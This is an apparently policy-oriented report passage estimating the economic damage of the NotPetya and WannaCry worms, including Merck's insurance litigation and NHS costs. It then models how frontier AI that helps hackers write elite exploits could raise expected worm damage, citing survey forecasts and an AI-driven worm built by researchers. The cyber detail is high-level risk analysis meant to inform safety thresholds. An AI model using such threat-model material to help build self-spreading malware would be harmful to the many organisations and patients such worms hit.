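The total is $1.8 billion. This is the firmest number available for NotPetya, because the companies reported most of it to their own investors. But it combines repair costs with lost revenue, which is larger than lost profit because a company that sells less also spends less on materials and transport. Summaries can confuse repair costs with lost revenue. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week Review* (2018), for example, describes Maersk's $300 million as money spent on recovery, although it includes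 lost revenue.

### Indirect losses among their customers

Crosignani and colleagues estimated the effect on other companies by comparing customers of the eight firms with similar companies that were not customers. Their example is two American makers of medical equipment. Firm A ships its goods with Maersk, and firm B ships with Evergreen, a competitor that NotPetya did not hit. If both firms were doing equally well before the attack and A does worse than B afterwards, the difference is probably due to the disruption at Maersk.

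The full comparison covers 15,781 companies from 2014 to 2018, including 233 customers of the eight firms. It uses this equation:

$$Y_{ijt} = \alpha + \beta\,(\text{Post}_t \times \text{Affected}_i) + \xi_i + \eta_{jt} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

Here $Y_{ijt}$ is company $i$'s profit before interest and tax in year $t$, divided by its assets. $\text{Post}_t$ equals 1 in 2017 and 2018, and $\text{Affected}_i$ equals 1 if the company is a customer of one of the eight. The term $\xi_i$ removes lasting differences between companies, and $\eta_{jt}$ removes anything that affected all companies in the same industry, country and size range (group $j$) that year. The term $\varepsilon_{ijt}$ is random variation. The coefficient $\beta$ is the extra change in profitability among the customers.

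In the preferred version, $\beta$ is −0.013, a fall of 1.3 percentage points, or about a quarter of the roughly 5 percent that a typical company in the sample earned on its assets. The result is statistically significant and changes little when the comparison group changes. As one would expect, customers with only one to four suppliers in the affected industry lost more, 2.9 points, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. The eight firms' own suppliers showed no significant loss.

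Crosignani and colleagues then convert this into a "conservative" $7.3 billion in lost profits, four times the direct loss. The conversion is the weak step. They say they combined the coefficient with the number of customers in each of four size groups, their average assets and their average profitability. According to the paper's summary statistics, the customers had combined assets of about $9.1 trillion and earned about $560 billion a year. A fall of 1.3 percentage points in profit relative to assets would be 1.3 percent of $9.1 trillion, or about $118 billion a year. Taking 1.3 percent of the $560 billion in profits instead gives $7.3 billion. The researchers appear to have done this, although it implies a much smaller effect than the one they measured.

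The $118 billion estimate isn't credible either. It would mean that each customer in the largest size group lost an average of about $1.8 billion a year, as much as all eight direct victims combined. The regression counts every company equally, so the average drop of 1.3 percentage points may mostly reflect smaller customers, and applying it to companies with $136 billion in assets exaggerates the total. If only the smaller half of the customers lost profit at that rate, the total would be about $4.3 billion. The study gives good evidence that NotPetya hurt the victims' customers, and several billion dollars is a plausible amount, but its data don't support $7.3 billion over other amounts in that range.

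### Why the total may be too high or too low

Direct and indirect losses total $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars. Halstead and Righetti found no other academic estimate with a published method, and they think this one could be too high or too low.

The ten-billion-dollar estimate may be too high because sales lost by one company can go to another. A manufacturer that could not ship with Maersk might have used Evergreen, and a shopper who could not find a Mondelez biscuit might have bought another brand. Crosignani and colleagues found evidence of such switching. Within six months, affected customers had 13 to 15 percent more new suppliers in the relevant industries than comparable companies did. Some sales were also postponed rather than lost, as at Beiersdorf.

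The comparison method can make this problem worse. Suppose firm A loses $10 million in profit because of the attack and its competitor, firm B, gains $4 million of that. Together they have lost $6 million, but the method measures the difference between their profits, which has changed by $14 million.

However, the total leaves out governments, hospitals, private companies and all of Ukraine, which had about 75 percent of the infections. It may also understate Merck's loss. The company claimed more than $1.4 billion in court, according to the ABA Journal's *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim*. Using that figure instead of $670 million would raise the eight firms' direct loss from $1.8 billion to about $2.5 billion.

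Gofman (2020), in discussion slides also titled *Pirates without Borders*, lists sales, credit and computer systems among the channels through which an attack can reach a victim's business partners. Some of the 233 customers may have had infections that they never announced. If so, part of the $7.3 billion is direct loss, though the combined total would not change.

### Estimates that include Ukraine

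Halstead and Righetti adjust the study's total to include Ukraine, where an infected computer probably cost less than in a richer country, and get roughly $17 billion worldwide. Even if they started from $12.4 billion, the adjustment adds at least $4.6 billion for Ukraine, about eight times what the country's finance minister claimed.

The minister, Oleksandr Danylyuk, said that NotPetya had cost Ukraine 0.5 percent of its GDP, or about $560 million in 2023 dollars. Halstead and Righetti use this claim for a second estimate:

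1. Ukraine had about 500,000 infections, so each cost about $1,100.
2. They scale the cost to each country's GDP per person. Germany's was 17 times Ukraine's, so a German infection would have cost about $19,000.
3. They multiply by a rough number of infections in each country and add up the results, which gives $2.6 billion for the world.

They consider this estimate less reliable because nobody can verify the minister's claim. In the same article, the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary". The companies' reported losses are a more direct reason to think $2.6 billion is too low. Subtracting Ukraine's share leaves about $2 billion for the rest of the world, but the eight companies alone reported $1.8 billion in 2017 dollars, or about $2.2 billion in 2023 dollars.

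The number of infections is uncertain too. The 500,000 comes from an anonymous expert at a security company in Ukraine, who extrapolated from what he had seen while helping large organisations recover. If that was 75 percent of the total, there were about 667,000 infections worldwide, and Halstead and Righetti use 664,000. They give the average cost as about $17,000 per infection:

$$\frac{\$11.3\text{ billion}}{664{,}000} \approx \$17{,}000$$

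The $11.3 billion is the study's unadjusted total in 2023 dollars. A total of $10 billion would give an average of about $15,000 per infected computer. The Council on Foreign Relations' lower estimate of about 200,000 infected computers would raise that average to $50,000.

Costs per machine appear to have varied widely, judging by the companies' own figures. Merck's reported loss for 2017 was about $17,000 for each infected machine, while Maersk's was about $6,000 for each server and PC it reinstalled. Most infections were in Ukraine, where the minister's claim implies about $1,100 each. A worldwide average of $17,000 is therefore possible only if it includes large losses among customers who had no infected machines, so it does not represent the cost of repairing a computer.

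Halstead and Righetti give more weight to the adjusted study than to the minister's claim, and settle on $10 billion as the order of magnitude of the damage. Elsewhere they give a plausible range of $3 billion to $10 billion, which excludes their own adjusted figure of $17 billion. Ten billion dollars is a reasonable round number for evidence this loose. Its agreement with Bossert's estimate supports it only weakly, because nobody knows what his estimate included and the study's total depends heavily on one doubtful conversion.

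Measuring the damage in dollars also understates how badly Ukraine suffered. Income per person there was a tenth to a twentieth of that in the other affected countries, so the same harm to someone's life comes to far fewer dollars.

### NotPetya and the severity levels

The eight companies' direct losses alone exceed the $1 billion level used by California, New York and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, and the usual $10 billion estimate is ten times that level. NotPetya is not known to have reached the casualty level. The New Jersey court noted that there was no evidence that the malware had injured or killed anyone.

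The highest estimate of NotPetya's damage, $17 billion, is far below the "hundreds of billions of dollars" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The worst-case version of the worm that Halstead and Righetti consider would cause about $100 billion in damage, which is also below that level. At 2017 exchange rates, $10 billion was about £8 billion, so even if all the damage had been in Britain, it would have been less than the tens of billions of pounds needed for a catastrophic rating in the UK's National Risk Register.

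NotPetya's margin over California's level is much smaller if SB 53 leaves out most lost revenue. Two of the eight companies, Mondelez and Nuance, report their repair costs separately. Investigation and repair made up $108 million of their combined $272 million in losses, or about 40 percent. If the same share applied to all eight, their repair costs would be about $720 million. Damage elsewhere, above all in Ukraine, might well bring the total past $1 billion, but not to $10 billion. This rough extrapolation from two companies excludes the value of unrecoverable data, but it shows that NotPetya could be either an obvious catastrophe or a borderline case, depending on which losses count.

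### Merck's dispute with its insurers

Merck spent more than five years in court over whether its insurance covered its losses from NotPetya. It had 26 "all risks" property policies, which together covered up to $1.75 billion after the first $150 million. Merck notified its insurers in July 2017. In August 2018 most of them refused to pay, citing an exclusion for loss from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents. By the time of the appeal, many insurers had settled, and the remaining eight were disputing about $700 million.

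The insurers argued that "hostile" means showing ill will or a desire to harm. Their consultant had concluded that people working for Russia were very likely behind the attack, so on this reading the exclusion applied. Merck disputed the attribution. It also argued that the exclusion covered only traditional warfare, and a trial court agreed in December 2021.

In May 2023 the Appellate Division upheld that decision. It held that the exclusion requires military action and that an attack on a civilian accounting company and its civilian customers does not qualify, whether or not a government launched it. Courts had previously applied such exclusions only to clear cases of war or military operations, such as a fire started by a military flare in Vietnam. The judges declined to say which cyberattacks, if any, would count as hostile or warlike. According to K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance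 Victory for Policyholders* (2023), this was the first appellate ruling on whether a war exclusion applies to a state-sponsored cyberattack. By then insurers were already proposing new wording for the exclusion.

The New Jersey ruling treated the damage from NotPetya as an insurable loss to commercial property, although the White House had described the incident as a Russian military attack and, as DW reported, as part of the Kremlin's effort to destabilise Ukraine. The two positions can both be correct, because the judges were interpreting a commercial contract and New Jersey law requires them to read exclusions narrowly.

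Whether the loss was physical was less contentious, but only because the policies defined physical loss or damage to include the "destruction, distortion or corruption" of data. A separate clause, headed "non physical damage", covered a company's losses while a malicious act kept its computers from working. Merck could claim under both. SB 53 has no such clause for interrupted business, and Merck's published totals do not separate damaged property from lost sales.

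The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, but Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, just before the scheduled argument, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024). The terms are confidential, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). The appeal concerned only whether the exclusion applied, so the ruling did not determine whether Merck's loss was closer to $670 million or $1.4 billion.

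## WannaCry and the cost to the National Health Service

WannaCry spread about six weeks before NotPetya and used the same leaked exploit, but researchers know much less about its cost. Estimates of the global cost range from a few hundred million dollars to $8 billion. The best-documented victim is the National Health Service (NHS) in England, where auditors, a government department and a university team all examined the damage. The two main estimates of the cost to the NHS still differ widely, at £5.9 million and £92 million.

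### What happened in May 2017

On Friday 12 May, WannaCry began encrypting files on Windows computers around the world and demanding $300 in bitcoin to unlock each machine. Unlike NotPetya, it spread directly from one organisation to another, using the EternalBlue exploit, so nobody had to open an attachment. Halstead and Righetti estimate that it infected about 230,000 computers in roughly seven hours.

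Microsoft's March patch protected most potential victims. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Cyber Risk Outlook 2018* (2018) estimates that WannaCry infected about 0.1 percent of the 400 million computers running the older versions of Windows it could attack. WannaCry still halted production at Renault-Nissan factories in France and Britain, and infected payment systems at PetroChina's petrol stations and 1,000 computers at Russia's interior ministry.

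The worm contained a kill switch. Before encrypting a computer's files, it checked for a web page at a gibberish address, and if the page existed, it did not encrypt them. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address that evening for a small fee. The worm kept spreading, but it no longer encrypted files on most newly infected machines. Without the kill switch, it might have reached tens of millions of computers. Nobody knows why the attackers included the check, though Hutchins has said signs in the code suggest they released the worm earlier than they intended.

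Victims paid the attackers less than $150,000 in total, and according to the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, no company that paid got its data back. The United States publicly blamed North Korea in December 2017, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged North Korean involvement highly likely. American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, in September 2018, according to the security company Adaptive Security.

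### A forecast made within three days

The most widely repeated estimates of WannaCry's cost, $4 billion and $8 billion, both come from Cyence, an American firm that modelled cyber risk for insurers. By 15 May, three days after the attack began, Cyence had put the cost of interrupted business at $4 billion. Insurance Journal (2017) reported this alongside a forecast from the US Cyber Consequences Unit, a non-profit research institute, which expected losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars and thought they were unlikely to exceed $1 billion. Headlines used the higher forecast, as in CBS News' *"WannaCry" ransomware attack losses could reach $4 billion* (2017).

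Cyence soon doubled its estimate to $8 billion, as Gallin (2017) reported on 23 May in *Re/insurance to take minimal share of $8 billion WannaCry economic loss*. The only public description of the method appears to be a brief one in Tech Wire Asia's *Real winners of the WannaCry ransomware attack?* (2017), which draws on the Wall Street Journal. Cyence considered how often companies back up their computers and what kind of business they do, and assumed that a company would need between one and 12 hours to resume normal operations. The estimate therefore models what typical companies might lose rather than counting the victims' actual losses, and the description doesn't explain why the total doubled. Some victims also needed much longer than 12 hours, including two English hospitals that were still sending emergency patients elsewhere four days after the attack.

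Cyence had little data on cyber losses. *Counting the cost* (Maynard, 2017), a report that Lloyd's of London produced with Cyence, explains that insurers have no authoritative record of these losses like the national and industry data they use for other risks. Insurance claims could not supply the missing data after WannaCry, because nearly nine in ten cyber policies were American and most of the infected computers were in other countries.

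News reports also disagreed about what the $8 billion covered. In late June, Reuters' *Second major cyber attack in two months disrupts businesses around world* (2017) gave it as Cyence's total for WannaCry and NotPetya together. Three weeks later, Reuters' *Global cyber attack could spur $53 billion in losses* (2017) gave it as the cost of WannaCry alone and added that Cyence put NotPetya at $850 million. Eight companies alone later reported $1.8 billion in losses from NotPetya, more than twice that estimate. The error is understandable, because most of them had not yet published their losses when Cyence made its estimate, but it is a good reason not to rely on the firm's equally early figure for WannaCry.

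Other estimates are lower. Johnson (2017), in *Here's one tally of the losses from WannaCry cyberattack*, reported that the chief executive of KnowBe4, an anti-phishing company, put the damage at more than $1 billion in the first four days because of "massive downtime" at large organisations. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies and the modelling company RMS had more time, and estimated direct costs and business disruption at about half a billion dollars. They put NotPetya at $2.5 billion to $3 billion, so they ranked the two attacks in the opposite order from Cyence. They did not publish their calculation either.

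### How GovAI reached $1 billion to $4 billion

Halstead and Righetti found no rigorous estimate of WannaCry's worldwide cost, so they made two of their own. For the upper one, they assume that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection, about $17,000:

$$230{,}000 \times \$17{,}000 \approx \$3.9\text{ billion}$$

They treat this as an upper bound because WannaCry did less damage to each machine. NotPetya made the whole disk unusable, while WannaCry encrypted data files and some backups, and a few victims decrypted their files. WannaCry also mainly hit individuals, public bodies and smaller firms rather than the multinational companies that account for much of NotPetya's cost. The true cost per infection was therefore probably well below $17,000.

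The bound is still only as reliable as the infection counts behind it. It rises to $5.1 billion with the Cambridge researchers' count of 300,000 WannaCry infections, and to $11.5 billion with the count of 230,000 and the lower estimate of NotPetya infections, which implies about $50,000 per infection.

The lower estimate starts from the £5.9 million that researchers calculated for English hospitals. Halstead and Righetti scale this up to the whole NHS and then to the world, and get about $1 billion. They have little confidence in the result because it depends on "highly subjective and uncertain assumptions".

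They also mention a simpler scaling method, which assumes that the world economy lost the same share of its output as the NHS lost of its budget. That gives $4.4 billion if the NHS lost £5.9 million and $68 billion if it lost £92 million. Both results are above the range they give and almost certainly too high, since WannaCry disrupted a third of England's hospital trusts and nothing suggests that it disrupted a third of the world's businesses. But the calculation shows how much the answer depends on the scaling rule and the NHS estimate used.

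### What WannaCry did to the NHS

NHS trusts run hospitals, ambulances and mental health services. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, found in its *Investigation* (2017) that WannaCry had disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 trusts. Thirty-four had infected devices that staff could no longer use. The other 46 reported disruption without infection, often because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution or could not reach records they shared with an infected trust. The worm also infected 595 GP practices (family doctors' surgeries).

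WannaCry infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1 percent of the NHS's total, and hospitals disconnected others to protect them. Staff went back to pen and paper, and five trusts diverted emergency ambulances to other hospitals. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, so Microsoft's March patch would have protected them. The NHS's IT body had told trusts in March and again in April to install it.

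NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments between 12 and 18 May. The count left out follow-up outpatient appointments, so officials applied the normal ratio of follow-up to first appointments and estimated a total of 19,494. Nearly two-thirds of that total is inferred. It excludes GP appointments, which nobody counted, but Computer Weekly later wrongly described all 19,000 as GP appointments. At least 139 of the patients affected had urgent referrals for possible cancer.

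For comparison, English hospitals cancelled about 164,000 outpatient appointments in the week before the attack. WannaCry therefore added about 12 percent to the usual number, concentrated in the trusts it infected.

### Why the two NHS estimates differ fifteenfold

The National Audit Office did not calculate a cost, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee asked the government for one. The Department of Health and Social Care responded with an estimate of £92 million in *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018). Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues estimated £5.9 million in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (2019).

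| | Ghafur and colleagues | Department of Health and Social Care |
|---|---|---|
| Lost patient care | £5.9 million | £19 million |
| IT support during the attack | Not counted | £0.5 million |
| Restoring data and systems afterwards | Not counted | £72 million |
| Organisations covered | 34 infected trusts | The whole NHS, including GPs |
| Basis | Hospital records, priced at standard rates | Assumptions about lost care and staff time |

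IT costs make up about £73 million of the department's total, equal to 85 percent of the gap between the two estimates. For patient care alone, the department's figure is only about three times the other estimate.

Ghafur and colleagues used records of every hospital admission, outpatient appointment and accident and emergency (A&E) visit in England from April to June 2017. They compared how activity changed at infected and uninfected trusts during the week of the attack, adjusting for the day of the week, bank holidays and lasting differences between hospitals. Infected trusts admitted about 6 percent fewer patients per day and had 6 percent fewer A&E visits. Over the week, they had about 1,100 fewer emergency admissions, 2,200 fewer planned admissions, 3,800 fewer A&E visits and 13,500 more cancelled outpatient appointments.

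The researchers then multiplied each number by the average price the NHS pays for that kind of care, such as £1,970 for an emergency admission or £97.50 for an outpatient appointment. The 95 percent confidence interval for the total is £3.6 million to £8.2 million. If WannaCry had infected every trust in England, the same method would give £35 million, which is less than half of the department's figure.

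The department based its £19 million figure for lost care on an assumption that the attack disrupted 1 percent of a normal week's care across the NHS, not on a measurement. For IT support during the attack, it assumed that each of the 80 disrupted trusts needed one specialist for five days. It estimated the £72 million for the aftermath from each organisation's size and how badly the attack had disrupted it, but had only "a few anecdotal reports" of actual costs. The department acknowledges that nobody collected cost data systematically, and says that collecting it afterwards would have placed a disproportionate burden on the NHS.

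The £5.9 million estimate is much better evidence for the losses it covers, but it leaves out too much to be the cost of the whole attack. It excludes GPs, the 46 trusts that reported disruption without infection, and all repair work. Barts Health, a large London trust, put its losses at about £4.8 million, including lost income and outside IT experts. That is about four-fifths of Ghafur and colleagues' estimate for all 34 infected trusts. If the average infected trust lost half as much as Barts, the 34 together would have lost about £82 million. The department's total is therefore plausible, even though its largest component is close to a guess.

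The £5.9 million figure may be too high in one respect. Hospital activity across all trusts that week was not significantly different from normal, which suggests that some patients went to uninfected hospitals instead, so their treatment was not lost to the NHS as a whole. As with NotPetya's indirect losses, this switching also exaggerates the difference between infected and uninfected hospitals.

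The official figure is still £92 million. In an October 2025 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2025), a health minister repeated it and said the department holds no data on the total economic impact of cyber incidents on NHS organisations.

### Whether patients died or suffered harm

According to the National Audit Office, NHS organisations reported no harm to patients from WannaCry. But Ghafur and colleagues point out that staff could not have filed safety reports while their computers were down.

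Ghafur and colleagues searched hospital records for extra deaths in A&E departments only. There were 310 in the week of the attack, compared with 360 the week before and 303 the week after. Their adjusted estimate for the whole country is 11 fewer deaths than in a normal week, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 48 fewer to 27 more. They also found no difference between infected and uninfected trusts, with an interval from 0.1 fewer to 0.1 more deaths per trust per day.

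This is fairly good evidence that WannaCry did not cause more than 50 deaths in A&E, which would have reached the threshold in SB 53. It can't rule out a smaller number. An extra 0.1 deaths per day at each infected trust with an A&E department would add up to about 20 over the week. The study also does not cover patients who died on a ward, at home, or months later because of a delayed diagnosis, and it does not measure serious injuries, which also count toward the SB 53 threshold. Ghafur and colleagues call mortality a crude measure of harm.

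The cost estimates barely reflect any harm to patients from delayed care. At £97.50 each, 139 cancelled cancer appointments add less than £14,000 to the total.

### WannaCry and the $1 billion level

WannaCry is a borderline case for the $1 billion threshold set by California and others. Cyence's estimates and most of GovAI's range reach that threshold, but the Cambridge estimate is only about $700 million, even in 2026 dollars. All of these estimates are far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

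The two NHS figures lead to different conclusions about the Cambridge total. At 2017 exchange rates, £92 million was about $120 million, or nearly a quarter of the Cambridge total for worldwide losses. That seems too large a share for one health service and suggests that the worldwide total was higher. The other figure, £5.9 million, was less than $8 million, or under 2 percent of the Cambridge total, and gives no such reason to doubt it.

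SB 53's focus on property makes WannaCry less likely to qualify. Cyence's original $4 billion estimate was for business interruption, most of which probably would not count. Among the NHS's losses, the cost of restoring data and systems is the most likely to count as property damage, but the department had almost no data on it. The £5.9 million figure is based on far better records, but it covers only care that hospitals did not provide, so perhaps none of it would count. A developer who uses WannaCry as a reference point for a $1 billion threshold therefore has to decide which losses to include before judging whether the incident meets it.

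## Estimating AI risk from the two 2017 worms

Halstead and Righetti use NotPetya and WannaCry to estimate that worms would do billions of dollars more damage a year if AI models let many more hackers write powerful exploits. That seems a reasonable order of magnitude if anyone can use such a model without safeguards, but the estimate is based on very little history and on judgments that experts dispute.

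### How bad the worms could have been

Both worms could have done much more damage. WannaCry contained a kill switch, NotPetya's makers aimed it at Ukraine, and Microsoft had patched the flaws the worms exploited before either attack. Halstead and Righetti compare four estimates of the damage that worst-case versions would have done. Three are their own, and the fourth is a set of scenarios that the insurance market Lloyd's of London published in 2019.

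| Worst case | Main assumption | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry spreads for 2 to 13 more hours | Infections double every 1.2 hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
| NotPetya hits every economy as hard as Ukraine's | The world loses 0.5 percent of its output | $408 billion |
| NotPetya destroys 5 percent of the world's computers | Each costs $500 to replace | $25 billion |
| Lloyd's "Bashe" scenarios | Ransomware spreads by email to at least 250,000 companies | $85 billion to $193 billion |

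The WannaCry calculation assumes that there was no kill switch and that nobody had installed the patch. It starts from $2 billion in damage after the first seven hours and assumes that damage grows in step with infections:

$$D(t) \approx \$2\text{ billion} \times 2^{t/1.2}$$

Here $t$ is the number of extra hours. After eight extra hours, the damage is about $210 billion. After 13, the worm has reached all of the roughly 400 million computers running vulnerable versions of Windows, and the damage is $3.9 trillion, nearly 5 percent of the world's yearly output. Halstead and Righetti think the upper end of this range is too high.

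The security company Kryptos Logic claimed that the kill switch prevented 14 million to 16 million infections, including repeat infections of the same machine. At the same rate of about $8,700 per infection, these would have cost $120 billion to $140 billion, or somewhat less without the repeats.

The two NotPetya calculations rely on claims by Ukrainian officials. The $408 billion figure extends the finance minister's doubtful estimate of Ukraine's losses to the whole world. Ukraine was also unusually exposed, because about 80 percent of its companies used the accounting software that delivered the worm. The replacement calculation takes 5 percent of about 2 billion computers, or 100 million, at $500 each. That comes to $50 billion, not the $25 billion that Halstead and Righetti give. Both figures leave out lost business, so they underestimate the total cost.

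The Lloyd's scenarios are more detailed. An employee opens a malicious email, and the ransomware spreads through the company's network and sends itself to everyone in the infected computers' address books. In the mildest scenario, it encrypts about 30 million computers and costs $85 billion:

- $50 billion in lost productivity and consumption at infected companies
- $8 billion for cleaning up
- $1 billion in extortion
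- $26 billion in indirect losses at other companies.

In the most severe scenario, the malware works on nearly all operating systems, infects 613,000 companies and deletes backups. Lloyd's calls the scenarios unlikely but plausible.

They imply a cost of about $2,800 or less per infected computer, far below the $17,000 that Halstead and Righetti estimate for NotPetya. The mildest scenario would cost $510 billion at $17,000 per computer, while the real WannaCry would have cost only about $640 million at $2,800. The cost per computer therefore matters about as much as the number of computers infected, and the evidence for the cost is no better than the evidence for the number.

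Lloyd's may have underestimated how far a worm can spread inside a company. Its scenarios assume that a worm infects about 15 percent of a typical victim's computers, and its researchers took about 40 percent as the practical limit. NotPetya infected about 70 percent of the computers at Ukraine's post office. It nearly destroyed all of Maersk's data, but one backup server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline.

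### Why they settle on about $100 billion

Halstead and Righetti argue that a worm's infections can't keep doubling, because it runs out of new machines to infect and defenders disconnect or patch the rest. They expect the spread to slow sharply once the worm has infected a third to a half of the vulnerable computers, which makes damage above $200 billion less plausible. Attackers could avoid this by delaying the damage until the worm had spread, but such a worm would be harder to write.

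Damage also probably grows more slowly than infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have to shut down, so losing the rest adds less damage. Cleaning 100 million machines may not cost 100 times as much as cleaning 1 million, since the same methods work for both. Halstead and Righetti's "subjective guess" is that this makes damage above $100 billion less plausible. The Lloyd's scenarios point to a similar amount.

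A loss of $100 billion would be a hundred times the level in California's SB 53. Even if the law counts only clean-up costs, those in the mildest Lloyd's scenario would be eight times that level. The attack would also have to meet the law's condition about human oversight. The threshold of "hundreds of billions of dollars" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, read literally, starts slightly above the loss in the harshest Lloyd's scenario. Halstead and Righetti read it as more than $100 billion, which two of the three Lloyd's scenarios would reach.

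### Better defences since 2017

All of these estimates except Lloyd's describe an attack in 2017, and computers are now harder to infect. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 computers that WannaCry had infected. By default, Windows no longer installs the old file-sharing system that EternalBlue attacked. Modern security software checks for suspicious behaviour as well as known malicious code, so it may detect a worm that uses an unknown flaw when an infected computer suddenly contacts many others. To do what EternalBlue did, an attacker today would probably need a chain of three or four exploits.

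Halstead and Righetti therefore treat their worst cases as close to the most damage a worm could do now, and suggest a range of $10 billion to $150 billion. The lower end is hard to justify because it equals the usual estimate for NotPetya, probably the most expensive cyberattack so far, and is ten times their lower estimate for WannaCry. When they apply the risk model to the survey answers, they use $1 billion to $150 billion instead.

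On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of the wider range is about $12 billion, and that of the narrower range is about $39 billion. For the same chance of an attack, the expected loss is therefore about three times as large with the narrower range.

### Why exploits are the bottleneck

In Halstead and Righetti's model, AI does not make each worm more damaging. It increases the number of people who can make one.

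The argument starts with the worms of 1998 to 2005, when individual hackers with modest skills reached huge numbers of computers. The ILOVEYOU worm of 2000 infected about 50 million computers. Most of these worms spread by email and needed someone to open an attachment. Email providers then improved their filters, and Microsoft changed how Windows installs updates, which raised the share of Windows XP users with current software from 5 to 90 percent. To spread as widely today, a worm would probably need an elite exploit, which works without any action by the victim.

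Brokers who resell exploits to governments pay $1 million or more for an elite exploit, which suggests that few people can write one. If ordinary professional hackers could, the supply would be large and the price would collapse. Halstead and Righetti also used an AI model to search a Google list of zero-day exploits that attackers had used since 2020. This preliminary analysis found about nine elite exploits, all from governments, spyware companies or, in one case, a prize-winning security researcher's team.

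EternalRocks, a less famous worm from 2017, supports the argument. It appeared about a month after the American hacking tools leaked and used seven of them, compared with WannaCry's two. It had no destructive payload, and its maker shut it down within weeks. The worm shows that someone could build complex self-spreading software quickly once the exploits were public. But nobody knows how skilled its maker was or how many people worked on it, so it is weak evidence about what a lone hacker could do.

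Elite exploits may not be necessary, however. Halstead and Righetti's reviewers suggested that a worm could combine many weaker exploits, rely on people visiting an infected website, or use AI to change its code as it spreads. Halstead and Righetti leave these possibilities for future research, and note that accounting for them might require different thresholds that models would reach sooner.

Researchers at the University of Toronto have since built a worm that uses AI in this way. Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff* (2026) reports that the worm compromised nearly three-quarters of a simulated corporate network in a week without human involvement. It finds different flaws on different machines, so patching one flaw does not stop it. It spread more slowly than NotPetya, which infected 20,000 of Merck's machines in five minutes, and defenders of a real network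 would have time to respond. Still, a developer who tests only for elite exploits could miss the danger of a worm like this.

### The risk model

The model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class it asks how likely it is that an attacker can build a destructive worm, and how likely it is that at least one would release it. The expected damage from the first major worm in a year is

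$$E = \left(1 - \prod_i (1 - c_i w_i)\right) \times D$$

where $c_i$ is the capability of class $i$, $w_i$ is its willingness, and $D$ is the damage from one attack. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks. The model stops at the first attack because a second is hard to predict. The first might lead defenders to improve security, or it might inspire imitators.

Halstead and Righetti made their own estimates and surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people who have scored highly in forecasting tournaments. The table gives the median answers for a world without further progress in AI, in the order authors / experts / superforecasters.

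| Attacker | Willing to release a destructive worm | Able to write an elite exploit | Able to do the rest of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 99% / 90% / 99% | 0% / 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% / 1% |
| Individual professional | 85% / 85% / 99% | 0.1% / 0% / 0.5% | 8% / 0% / 7% |
| Team of 10 | 4% / 60% / 90% | 6% / 1% / 25% | 33% / 5% / 50% |
| State team of 100 | 4% / 57% / 18% | 33% / 27% / 70% | 100% / 55% / 95% |
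| State team of 1,000 | 3% / 35% / 5% | 95% / 94% / 95% | 100% / 98% / 99% |

The people most willing to release a worm generally can't make one, and those with the skills usually have better uses for them. Beyond that, the estimates differ widely. Multiplying these medians gives a yearly chance of a major worm of about 4 percent using Halstead and Righetti's answers, 26 percent using the superforecasters' and 38 percent using the experts'. This is a simplification, because Halstead and Righetti ran simulations over the full range of answers, but it shows how much the estimate depends on whether states and criminal gangs would want to attack.

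The size of the risk is also uncertain because it depends on whether an AI model can do more than write the exploit. Suppose a model gives individual professionals a 25 percent chance of being able to write an elite exploit. Using the same shortcut and Halstead and Righetti's medians, the yearly chance of a major worm rises only from about 4 to 6 percent, because most of these hackers still can't do the rest of the work. If the model can do that work too, the chance rises to about 25 percent. Halstead and Righetti think a model that writes elite exploits would probably be good at the other steps, since both depend on general coding ability, and that seems likely.

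The model also assumes that everyone in a class is equally capable. This doesn't fit a scenario in which only a quarter of professional hackers gain an ability. Survey respondents put the number of such hackers at 10,000 to 100,000, so a quarter would be at least 2,500 people. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, they might have made the number of attackers a separate part of the model.

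The simulations suggest that the new capability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. The upper bound of each 90 percent confidence interval is ten to a hundred times the lower bound.

### What the survey found

Halstead and Righetti ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts took part in the first round, in July and August 2025. The second round, in December and January, again had 13 superforecasters, but only four experts responded. The experts were people the researchers could easily reach, and some had commented on drafts of the report.

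The main question described a hypothetical study from the end of 2025, in which a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone and full-time for three months, manage to write elite exploits with the help of frontier AI. Respondents were to assume that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards. The results come from the first round:

| Median forecast for 2026 | Without the capability | With the capability |
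|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion, experts | About 12% | 41% |
| Chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion, superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all destructive worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Expected damage from all destructive worms, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Halstead and Righetti summarise this as a rough tripling of the probability and a two- to fivefold rise in expected damage. These increases are more believable than the dollar amounts. An expected loss of $15 billion a year, before any help from better AI, equals one and a half NotPetyas every year, whereas the historical average since 2009 is less than $1 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti also find the respondents' starting figures implausible and give more weight to their other estimates.

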